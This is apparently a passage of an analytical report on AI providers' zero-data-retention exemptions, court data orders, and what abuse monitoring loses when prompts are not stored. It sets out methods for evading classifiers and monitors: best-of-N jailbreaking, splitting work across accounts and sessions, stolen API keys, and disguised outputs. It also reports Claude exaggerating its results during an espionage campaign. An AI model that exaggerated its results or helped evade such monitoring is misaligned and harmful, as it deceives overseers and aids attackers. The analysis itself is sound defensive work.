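Enterprise customers thus depended on how the judge read her own order, which ordinary API customers could not predict or control. OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs' theory made no sense for the API, where customers could not pick out incriminating entries to delete. It also said the plaintiffs had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Wang kept the API in the order anyway. On June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein declined to overturn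 the order, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

OpenAI's general duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, on terms both sides agreed to. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep saving outputs from accounts linked to web domains the plaintiffs had named, many of which appear to be small news sites.

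OpenAI said in an October 2025 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it still held some data from April to September of that year. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. That data may therefore still include text from some ordinary API customers outside Europe, which should have been deleted from their logs after 30 days. In November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties in the case were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling.

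The court has also ordered OpenAI to hand over data, which is a greater intrusion than preserving it. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld orders for the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade users' privacy. The logs came from consumer conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, so the ruling did not expose API customers' text.

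The plaintiffs later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported in July 2026. Accusations like this give providers a reason to delete less data when a lawsuit looks likely.

A court can still order a company that uses ZDR to hand over text from its own records. But if someone sues the insurer and demands its records, the insurer will know about the demand and can contest it, whereas an API customer in the Times case could lose control of its data through a dispute in which it had no part.

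### How far safeguards reduce the risks

Anthropic responds to these worries by limiting how long it keeps data and who can open it. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it automatically deletes retained text after 30 days, and by default none of its staff can read that text. A small set of approved reviewers can open the text through a controlled route, for example when software has flagged something. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys.

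If a bank buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stays with the cloud provider. The bank may already have approved that provider to hold its data, which removes some of the work of taking on a new vendor.

Like Microsoft's controls on human review, these measures protect data fairly well against curious employees but less well against theft. A short retention period limits what an intruder can take, but an intruder who bypassed the controlled route might not appear in the access log.

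Safeguards on stored data offer even less protection against a court order. Anthropic's 30-day limit has an exception for legal duties, and a similar exception in OpenAI's terms allowed the 2025 court order to require that 30-day logs be kept indefinitely. OpenAI stored those logs separately, which kept most of its staff from accessing them but did not reduce the amount of data kept. Customer-managed encryption keys could help more, because a provider without the key can hand over only unreadable text, though a court might then order the customer to decrypt it.

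Anthropic can also keep flagged text well past the 30 days. For a security firm that studies malware or a drug company that tests toxic compounds, that text could include some of its most valuable research.

An insurer that has promised its clients that no outside firm will store their files would have to renegotiate, use a model still available with zero data retention, or keep the monitoring records in its own cloud account. Anthropic announced that last option later in 2026.

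## Who is granted an exemption and on what grounds

A business that doesn't want an AI provider to store its prompts needs the provider's agreement. For their ordinary models, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic decide on customers' requests, while Google exempts any customer with a certain type of contract. The most capable models have stricter rules.

| Provider | Who can be exempt | What the customer does | Published test for risk of misuse |
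|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Customers and partners with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Applies, and vouches for its own safeguards | Dropped in late 2024 |
| OpenAI | "Eligible" customers | Gets approval and accepts extra requirements | None now; "low likelihood of misuse" in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Customers that Anthropic approves, one organisation at a time | Asks the sales or account team | None |
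| Google Cloud | Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement | Nothing | None |

### The route at each provider

As of June 2026, Microsoft accepts applications for modified abuse monitoring only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. It does not name the programmes. In its 2025 guidance on restricted services, Microsoft promised to reply within five to ten business days but said some replies could take longer.

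Customers may not be able to get an account team by asking for one. In March 2024, eDiscovery Today quoted Microsoft pages showing that the application form was open only to "managed customers" and partners, and that the company was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. A small law firm without either status would have had no way to apply, even with an excellent reason for privacy.

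OpenAI requires prior approval and "acceptance of additional requirements", and directs interested customers to its sales team. An approved customer is responsible for its users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers the controls to "qualifying organizations". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes another OpenAI text offering ZDR to customers with "a qualifying use-case". These phrases leave it unclear whether OpenAI assesses the organisation, the use or both.

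OpenAI also ties exemptions to where data is stored. A customer that wants its data stored outside the United States must first get approval for one of OpenAI's abuse monitoring controls and sign an amendment on retention. For Australia, Canada, Japan and several other regions, the control must be either modified abuse monitoring or ZDR. A Canadian retailer might therefore apply for an exemption to keep its data in Canada, even if it doesn't object to OpenAI's staff reading flagged prompts.

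In July 2024, Anthropic said that "some enterprise API customers" might have zero-retention arrangements, subject to its approval, and its 2026 wording still requires approval. For Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic's *Zero data retention* limits the arrangement to "qualified accounts" on the Enterprise plan. The account team submits the request internally, and Anthropic turns the setting on after confirming eligibility. The page does not list the criteria for qualifying.

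According to Google Cloud, software checks the traffic to Google's ordinary models, and Google may log a customer's prompts only if the software finds suspicious activity that needs investigation. Google can keep those prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees assess them. These rules apply only to customers on the standard online terms. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that larger buyers typically negotiate, are exempt from the logging by default.

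A company that signed that agreement years ago to rent storage and servers gets the exemption without asking, and perhaps without anyone at Google considering how it plans to use an AI model. The text exempts these customers from logging but does not say that the automated checks stop.

Google's rules for everyone else have become stricter. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* also exempted customers who paid by invoice, limited storage to 30 days and included an exemption request form. By April 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* no longer mentioned invoiced billing, but customers on the standard terms could still request an exception. The August 2026 version of the monitoring page still had the form, but its storage limit was longer, at 90 days. By November, the rules for Google's ordinary models no longer included the form.

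Google also sells its models through the Gemini Developer API, a simpler service popular with small businesses. Its documentation says customers can request ZDR for a project, but they have struggled to find out how. In *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, a 2026 thread started by T_tax on Google's developer forum, more than a dozen paying customers asked for the procedure. One helps teachers mark handwritten school essays, and another runs a fortune-telling service that would not send real users' questions until Google approved it.

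A Google representative offered to contact some customers privately. A later reply linked to the same documentation and recommended Google's enterprise cloud platform for stronger controls. One customer complained that the documentation "provides no process whatsoever". Moving to the enterprise platform wouldn't necessarily help a small firm, because it would normally be on the standard terms, which no longer come with a form.

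### How Microsoft changed its grounds

Microsoft once published a test for exemptions based on what the customer intended to do. The June 2024 version of its data privacy page described customers whose data was sensitive, confidential or legally regulated "but where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low". These customers could apply for an exemption if they met further criteria and attested to specific uses. The page gave the same reasons for wanting an exemption as Microsoft's forum reply of February 2023.

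Other Microsoft material from that year matches this. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, as of July 2024, required every customer to register its intended uses and put "additional use case restrictions" on exemptions. In August, Jeong (2024) asked on Microsoft's help forum, in *How can I opt out of human review for my data*, about analysing a research collection of hospital records. Jeong understood the collection's licence to require opting out of human review. The moderator replied that the exemption was for "trusted customers with low-risk scenarios".

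An earlier case suggests that Microsoft also considered who the end users were. Mihaylova (2023), in *Azure Open AI- Content filtering*, wrote on behalf of an organisation building a chatbot for people in crisis. The filters kept blocking words such as "fight" and "sex" that are hard to avoid when reporting abuse, so the organisation had applied to change both the filters and the abuse monitoring. But the chatbot option on the filter form was "Limited to internal users only", and the organisation's bot was meant for the public.

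Microsoft removed the published test in two steps. By November 3, 2024, its *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service* had dropped the general registration and the use-case restrictions but kept the rule about account teams. For an exemption, it mentioned only unspecified "additional requirements". The data privacy page still had the "likelihood" passage on November 15, but no longer had it by January 4, 2025. The page's change log lists two revisions between those dates. The December revision mostly dealt with a new storage feature, so Microsoft probably removed the passage on November 18, when it rewrote the section on abuse monitoring.

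By July 2025, Microsoft's abuse monitoring page gave different grounds. It described customers who handle highly sensitive or confidential data, "or otherwise may conclude that they don't want" Microsoft to store and review their prompts, or have no right to allow it. The earlier text also mentioned customers' own conclusions, but only for uses that were both sensitive and unlikely to cause harm. The words "or otherwise" made a customer's preference a sufficient reason to apply.

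Microsoft may still apply a risk test that it no longer publishes. Its 2025 guidance lists modified abuse monitoring as a restricted service, available only for certain uses. The application form also has items on misuse. In *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, Eight (2025) asked for help with two of them, which required applicants to declare that they would put systems in place to ensure compliance with Microsoft's code of conduct and that they understood the risks of turning monitoring off.

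The moderator suggested filters, restricted access, staff training, a plan for incidents, and detailed logs of prompts and outputs. A customer that followed this advice would store on its own servers much the same log that Microsoft had agreed not to keep. The moderator also said opting out turns off Microsoft's automated tools, but according to Microsoft's documentation, automated review may continue.

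Microsoft has not justified the looser wording, but that continuing review may do so. The November 2024 revision let AI models review exempt customers' prompts and outputs as they passed through. An exemption therefore removed less checking than before, so Microsoft had less need to establish in advance that the customer's use was harmless. By 2026, Microsoft had also added that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. The published rules now focus more on how dangerous the model is than on the customer's intended use.

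### A bank, a start-up and a stolen key

A large bank that wants an internal assistant should qualify for an exemption with almost any provider. It probably has a Microsoft account team and a negotiated contract with Google, and it can tell OpenAI and Anthropic exactly who will use the tool. The risk of misuse is also fairly low, because employees log in under their own names and the bank can discipline them. The bank would pass either a test of risk or a test of commercial standing, so its approval is weak evidence of which one the provider used.

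Under Microsoft's 2024 rules, a start-up whose app had a million anonymous users, for example, was unlikely to be a managed customer and would have struggled to show a low likelihood of misuse, because it didn't know who its users were. Under the later wording, the start-up still needs an account team or an eligible programme, but wanting privacy is sufficient reason to apply. If it grew into a major Azure customer, it could meet the published conditions without learning anything more about its users.

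A Cloud Master Agreement with Google would exempt the same start-up automatically. OpenAI would hold it responsible for its users' conduct, which is difficult to guarantee when it doesn't know them. Microsoft says its tool for finding abusive end users works only if the customer attaches an identifier to each request. The start-up could generate a random identifier for each device, but a banned user could come back with a new device.

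The essay-marking service, by contrast, uses the model for very low-risk work. Its prompts are pupils' schoolwork with the names removed. On risk alone it should qualify before the start-up, but it had to ask on a public forum how to apply.

In the third case, a thief steals an access key from a reputable engineering firm with an approved exemption. The provider had good reason to approve the firm, but the exemption applies to the firm's account, so it also covers requests the thief sends through that account. Willing reports that Anthropic has said some real misuse involved stolen business credentials. None of the published criteria could screen out this thief, because the theft happens after the approval.

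The conditions attached to an exemption can make theft less likely. Restricting who can use the service, as the moderator advised Eight, should help. Anthropic blocks organisations with ZDR from calling its API directly from a web browser, so their developers have little reason to put a key in a web page's code, where any visitor could copy it. A thief who gets a key another way can still use it from a server.

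Judging by these cases, the published criteria select mainly for size and commercial standing. This has some value for safety, because the provider knows who an established customer is and whom to call when something looks wrong, and the customer has a reputation to lose. But a large company may also have many thousands of logins and many API keys, and the provider has usually met only the people who signed the contract.

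### Passing an exemption on to other users

When an exempt customer builds a product for other people, such as a contract-review tool for law firms, the product's users benefit from the exemption without applying for it. For example, in 2024 eDiscovery Today relayed the finding that Microsoft had opted its own Copilot assistant out of review by Microsoft employees, while many Azure customers could not apply for an exemption. The author who found this called it "a bad look". Copilot's business users got a protection that most of their employers could not have obtained for their own software on Azure.

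Intermediaries can pass on an exemption more directly. A gateway is a service that forwards requests from many developers to several AI providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains how developers can enforce ZDR for individual requests. If a gateway relies on its own agreements with the providers, a developer could benefit from ZDR by changing a setting, without a provider reviewing the developer's business.

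Small, harmless customers can get around rules that favour large ones by going through an intermediary. But the intermediary then does the vetting, and it may know little more about a user than an email address and payment card. OpenAI makes customers answer for their users, so it can hold the intermediary responsible after an incident, but that is not evidence that the intermediary checks its users well enough to prevent one.

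### Unpublished criteria and numbers

All four companies leave important parts of their rules unpublished. Microsoft does not explain how a customer gets an account team, which programmes are eligible or which advanced models have stricter criteria. OpenAI does not list its additional requirements, and Anthropic does not define a qualified account. Google's rule is the clearest, since a customer either has the contract or does not, but Google does not publish what a company must spend or promise to get one.

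Some secrecy is reasonable, because a dishonest applicant could use a detailed list of acceptable uses to decide what to write on the form. That reason doesn't apply to totals, yet none of the four providers publishes how many customers are exempt, how many applications it refuses or what share of its traffic the exemptions cover. If exempt customers send 1% of a provider's requests, the provider can probably accept weaker monitoring of them, but if they send 40%, a large part of its traffic would go unlogged.

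### Checking, narrowing and withdrawing an approval

An approval applies to a particular account, so a customer first has to check that its work runs in the right one. On Azure, Microsoft stops storing prompts only for the approved subscription, the unit Azure uses for billing and access. A company with several subscriptions should check that "ContentLogging" is "false" in each one, on Azure's website or with a one-line command.

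OpenAI shows approved customers a "Data Retention" tab in their settings. Anthropic displays the retention period under its privacy controls and keeps an audit log of each time it enables ZDR for Claude Code. Google's monitoring page describes no such indicator, so a Google customer would have to check its contract. Like the value on Azure, these displays show only the provider's own settings.

Staff can also work outside an exemption without noticing. If a programmer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account or uses a key from another organisation, the company's ZDR does not cover the session. Administrators can force logins to go through the approved organisation, but they have to set this up themselves.

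Providers can narrow an exemption after granting it. OpenAI, for example, can impose either Safety Retention or Private Retention by giving written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for severe risks, but Private Retention has no such condition. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. A customer that has done nothing suspicious could therefore lose zero data retention for a model but keep most of its protection from human review.

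Google's exemption has a similar limit. Google may log prompts to and responses from models it designates as "Google Frontier Models", even when the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement. In November 2026, the only such model was a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google keeps the logs inside the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days, and its staff may not review them.

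Microsoft describes no formal procedure for revoking an exemption, other than limiting a customer's access or asking it to accept human review again. It expects exempt customers who want to avoid an interruption to be ready to respond to a warning. The engineering firm with the stolen key would need its own records to respond, since Microsoft would have no stored prompts to show it. If the firm had chosen the exemption so that no log would exist anywhere, it might be unable to tell the thief's requests from its engineers'.

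## What misuse detection loses when nothing is stored

Real-time classifiers keep running under zero data retention, so a provider still checks an exempt customer's traffic as it passes. But the provider can no longer compare the text of one request with another, or reread a request after learning something new. How much this matters depends on the kind of misuse, because abuse monitoring combines three capacities that need different data:

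| Capacity | What the provider has to keep | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one request | Nothing after the answer has gone out | Remains |
| Counting flags per account | A tally or scores, without the text | May remain, depending on the provider |
| Comparing content across requests and accounts | Prompts and outputs, or data derived from them | Lost, apart from content kept under an exception |

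### Judging, counting and comparing

A single request often contains more than the latest question. Chat software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and an agent's request may include the results of many previous steps. A classifier can check all of this without the provider storing it, but it cannot check anything the customer's software leaves out, such as a conversation held yesterday or on another account.

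A provider can count an account's flags without storing its prompts. Anthropic keeps its classifier results under ZDR, so it can still tell, for example, that an account has triggered 40 flags this month. OpenAI also applies its cybersecurity thresholds to ZDR accounts, which implies that it keeps some kind of tally too.

Some misuse is visible only when conversations are compared. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question in ordinary work, but the two together, about the same company, could be preparation for a break-in.

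Anthropic gives a different example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets through. If a classifier has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance of at least one success but also sets off nearly 300 flags. Counting the flags would expose the attack without any stored text. Best-of-N is therefore a weaker argument for keeping prompts than Houze's example, in which neither question needs to set off a flag. Anthropic cited both best-of-N and larger patterns, such as espionage, to justify requiring retention for its most capable models.

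If a provider learns of a new jailbreak or receives a tip about a customer, it can also search a 30-day log for earlier signs of misuse. Under ZDR, it can only monitor requests from that point on.

Detection also loses confirmation by a person. Anthropic argues that even as automated review improves, a person who looks at a flag still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without review by its own staff, which covers both missed misuse and false alarms. Microsoft does not say how much less accurate, but simple arithmetic shows where the errors would come from.

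### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier has a 20% chance of flagging each request from a malicious user and a 1% chance of flagging each request from an honest one, independently of other requests. There are 100,000 accounts, 10 of them malicious. Each account sends 50 requests.

If the provider looks only at single requests, it gets about 100 flags from the malicious accounts and about 50,000 from the honest ones, so about one flag in 500 comes from an attacker. Even if the provider blocks every flagged request, 80% of the attackers' requests still get through.

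Counting flags per account works far better. If the provider selects accounts with at least four flags, it catches 99.4% of malicious accounts and only 0.16% of honest ones. But honest accounts are so much more numerous that only about 10 of the roughly 170 accounts selected are malicious. Someone must look at the content to tell them apart.

The provider could raise the threshold to six flags. It would still catch 95% of the malicious accounts and would wrongly single out only about one honest account, so on these assumptions it would hardly need to read anything.

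The trouble is that honest users are not all alike. A poison-control centre asks about toxins all day, and a firm that tests clients' security asks about break-ins. Suppose that 1,000 of the honest accounts belong to such specialists and that the classifier flags 10% of their requests:

| Flags needed | Malicious accounts caught, of 10 | Honest accounts flagged, if all are alike | Honest accounts flagged, if 1,000 are specialists |
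|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8,900 | 9,800 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 160 | 910 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 1 | 385 |

When the customers include specialists, even the strict threshold flags about 40 honest accounts for each malicious one. A reviewer could clear many of them quickly by reading a few prompts. Without the text, the provider can suspend all the flagged accounts, ignore the flags or ask the customers to explain themselves. Microsoft asks for explanations when it emails exempt customers about suspected abuse, but an attacker can also write a plausible one.

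Counting flags per account fails if an attacker spreads requests across many accounts. If one attacker sends two requests from each of 25 accounts, no account can reach the threshold of four flags. Lowering the threshold to two would catch one of the 25 accounts on average, but it would also flag thousands of honest customers. If the provider knew that the 25 accounts belonged together, it could add up their flags and would again have a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker.

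A provider can sometimes link an attacker's accounts without reading prompts, for example through a shared payment card or network address. If the attacker uses different ones for each account, similar wording or a common target may be the only remaining link, and the provider needs the content to find it.

Few attackers could obtain 25 exempt accounts, since most providers approve customers one at a time. An attacker is more likely to steal a large customer's key, and counting flags also works badly then, because the customer's own flags obscure the thief's. Suppose an engineering firm normally sends 5,000 requests a week and gets 50 flags, and the thief adds 50 requests and about 10 flags. The firm's weekly total would vary by about seven in either direction by chance, so a rise from 50 to 60 would barely stand out. Exemptions go mainly to large customers, whose heavy traffic makes a thief's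 flags hardest to notice.

### How well real-time classifiers work

The best argument that ZDR is safe enough is that a good classifier can stop the most dangerous requests immediately. Anthropic has published detailed tests of one such system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system uses one classifier to check prompts and another to check the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what is harmful and what is allowed.

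That version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer.

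The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with its prompt. To save money, their final system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very cheap test that reuses calculations the model made while writing its answer. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second, more expensive classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

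The team ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Neither stage depends on a stored log, so the method is compatible with zero data retention.

In a separate test, participants competed for bounties by looking for a single method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as one from an unprotected model. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one such vulnerability, but no attack that met this standard for all eight questions.

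This is a strong result, but the improvement over the older design is less certain. In the same paper, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The models and some test conditions also changed between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked universally against an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

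The results apply to one group of topics. Very few customers need detailed instructions for a nerve agent, so a provider can firmly block such requests. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so a classifier that refused every request to scan a network would make the model useless to many legitimate customers.

The tests also measured whether one method could get detailed answers past the classifiers, but not how much somebody could assemble from harmless-looking answers given to several accounts. An exchange classifier can recognise the pieces of a request when they arrive in the same prompt, but it has no record of pieces that arrived in earlier requests.

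Even so, the long time it takes to find a weakness helps a provider that only counts flags. Finding the one successful attack took 30 hours. An attacker who spent that long on a single account would probably set off many flags before succeeding, unless the account's legitimate traffic hid them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which each request could look harmless on its own. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

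The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the framework gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Their own software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results from different sessions, so Claude never needed the full plan.

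Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack. It does not say which data led to the detection, but some of the signs it describes can be seen without stored text. At its busiest, the operation sustained several actions per second, too many for a person. The attackers also sent Claude far more data than it wrote back, which is more consistent with analysis of stolen files than with requests for explanations. Under ZDR, a provider could still record the number, timing and length of requests.

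But those signs are ambiguous on a business account. An insurer processing claims overnight also sends requests faster than anyone can type and gets short summaries back from long documents. Metadata (records about a request, not its text) might show that an operation was automated without showing whether it was criminal.

Text was more clearly necessary for the investigation. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Without the targets' names or addresses, it would have had difficulty knowing whom to warn. The investigators also learned that Claude had often exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. They could hardly have learned that from a count of requests.

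Anthropic does not say what retention terms applied to the attackers' accounts, but its detailed findings suggest that it had a lot of content to read. If the campaign had run through an exempt account, Anthropic might still have noticed the unusual volume and closed the account, but it would have had much less to tell the victims.

### The stolen Azure keys

Microsoft's best-documented case began in July 2024, when, according to the company, its AI incident team learned that somebody was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team cancelled the key but soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board.

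Microsoft traced the abuse to a network it calls Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains how members collected publicly exposed customer credentials, used them to enter AI services and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images. Slides about the case record that Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers.

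According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company first discovered prohibited content made with customers' keys, and its investigation then revealed the theft. This order matters for retention because the images led to the discovery of the theft. The complaint also mentions three people who got into the service unlawfully but did not appear to make any prohibited content. Thieves who use a stolen key for ordinary work may be much harder to notice.

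Microsoft has not explained exactly how it learned of the first images. A real-time classifier might have flagged them without storing anything. The other keys on the message board came from outside Microsoft's logs, and the company later improved its monitoring of public discussion ("social listening"), which works equally well for exempt customers.

Stored content seems to have mattered more once the investigation began. Microsoft analysed thousands of malicious prompts and the resulting images, concluded that the users had deliberately worked around its filters, and then fixed the weaknesses they had used. Without the prompts, it would have known that some images got through but might not have known why.

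Some of the evidence may have come from elsewhere. Microsoft attaches a label called Content Credentials to images made with its AI, which helped investigators trace many of the pictures they found. According to Microsoft, the network's own server also recorded users' prompts and saved copies of their images. After the company seized a website and filed its lawsuit, members of the group began to blame one another and send in tips. A provider that stores nothing can still use such evidence, but only after the images or the criminals have been found.

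The complaint does not say whether any of the robbed customers had an exemption. At least some probably did not, since investigators had so many prompts, although the prompts could also have come from the network's server.

An exempt customer might not have had the prompts either. Graeber explains in *Artificial authentication* that a request made with an Azure API key does not identify the user, and that the standard log available to customers records details such as the request's time and length but not its text. A customer can set up a separate gateway to record the text. If it hasn't, and Microsoft has agreed to store nothing, neither the customer nor Microsoft has a copy of the thief's prompts.

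### Split work and borrowed accounts in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which resemble the worked example. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations and broke the project into harmless-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

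Free accounts can't have ZDR, so Anthropic had its ordinary records. It does not say what first drew its attention to the developer. But it could describe how the parts of the developer's work fitted together, from fake login pages to a program that recorded what people typed in a messaging app, which it could not have done from a separate score for each request.

A group in northern Yemen developing software for guided rockets and missiles also split its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches all look ordinary on their own, and only an unreasonably strict classifier would block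 a price enquiry.

Other attackers used stolen accounts. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist targeted political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among the keys, which mixed the attacks with the owners' legitimate traffic and spread them over several accounts.

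These cases support Anthropic's claim that stolen business credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. They do not show that monitoring detects stolen credentials quickly, since three weeks or a month is a long time for an attack to continue. Anthropic does not say whether the owners of the keys had ZDR, so the delay could be due to missing records or to the difficulty of spotting a thief even with full records.

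Several people can also be behind one account. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operators had logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic found that link in login records, which a provider can keep without keeping prompts. But a count of the flags on the relay account would have combined all its customers, and only the messages could show which customer was working on viruses.

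Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic needed the content of the operator's exchanges with Claude to confirm the case. Those exchanges included forged government documents and instructions to insert pro-Russian talking points into radio stories. If the account had been exempt, Anthropic could have watched for new flags but would have had no earlier conversations to check.

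### A platform that used ZDR to hide its content

One case in Anthropic's 2026 account directly involved zero data retention. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help in developing vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous, and this project was to take place at a military research institute.

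The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used a ZDR service to conceal the content. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not allege that the scientists intended harm.

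Here the real-time classifier provided both the protection and the first clue. But Anthropic investigated because of the military connection in the application, which it had to read the text to assess. Anthropic says the request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that this one arrived some other way, though Anthropic may instead have kept the text under its ZDR exception for flagged content.

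Much of what Anthropic learned about the platform could also have come from outside the ZDR service. The developers built their product with Claude through unofficial resellers and accounts under false identities. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the developers returned within days, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions, whose data Anthropic does store. They had Claude help write code that would send sensitive biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic does not specify which facts it learned from which traffic, but it might have learned much less if the developers had kept all their work inside the ZDR service.

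Anthropic reports that the platform's customers continued to reach its models "through ZDR partners" after the bans, and that it is still banning accounts as it detects them. The classifier could keep blocking dangerous requests from these researchers, but blocking a request does not identify the person who sent it or stop them from trying elsewhere.

A second biology case shows what stored text can add even when the classifiers work. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks discussing experiments on bird flu with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of research, so all the exchanges were with weaker models. Anthropic examined the exchanges in detail and concluded that Claude had given mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. With only a list of flags, Anthropic would have known that someone was asking about a dangerous virus, but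 could not have judged how much the answers helped. Anthropic does not state the account's retention terms.

These cases don't show how common misuse is among exempt customers. Companies can publish only the operations they discover, and they have the most data on customers whose prompts they keep. If few published cases involve ZDR accounts, careful approval may be keeping attackers out, or attackers on those accounts may be harder to find.

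## Mandatory retention for the most capable models

Most of the exemptions described so far depend on who the customer is. In June 2026, Anthropic made its exemptions depend on the model as well. Vetting a bank makes misuse of its account less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage if misuse occurs. A thief with the bank's access key can do far more harm with a model that finds unknown flaws in software than with one that only drafts letters. A provider might therefore grant the bank ZDR on an older model and refuse it on a newer one.

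A more capable model can also do harm when every user is honest, and vetting customers does not prevent this. An agent that works alone for hours may break into a system that nobody asked it to touch, or carry on after its user tells it to stop.

### The rule of June 9, 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale and has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its term for models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and pose elevated risk if misused. It would keep prompts and outputs from both models for at least 30 days, on every platform that offered the models, and then delete the data automatically.

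The change mattered only to organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already kept data from its other customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that using either model would override a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything but safety.

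Earlier models stayed under their existing terms, since Anthropic justified mandatory retention by the jump in capability. A customer could keep ZDR by not upgrading, or use both kinds of model. On Anthropic's own platform, customers set retention for each workspace, a separate area within an account. A law firm could turn retention on for research into published cases and leave it off for client files.

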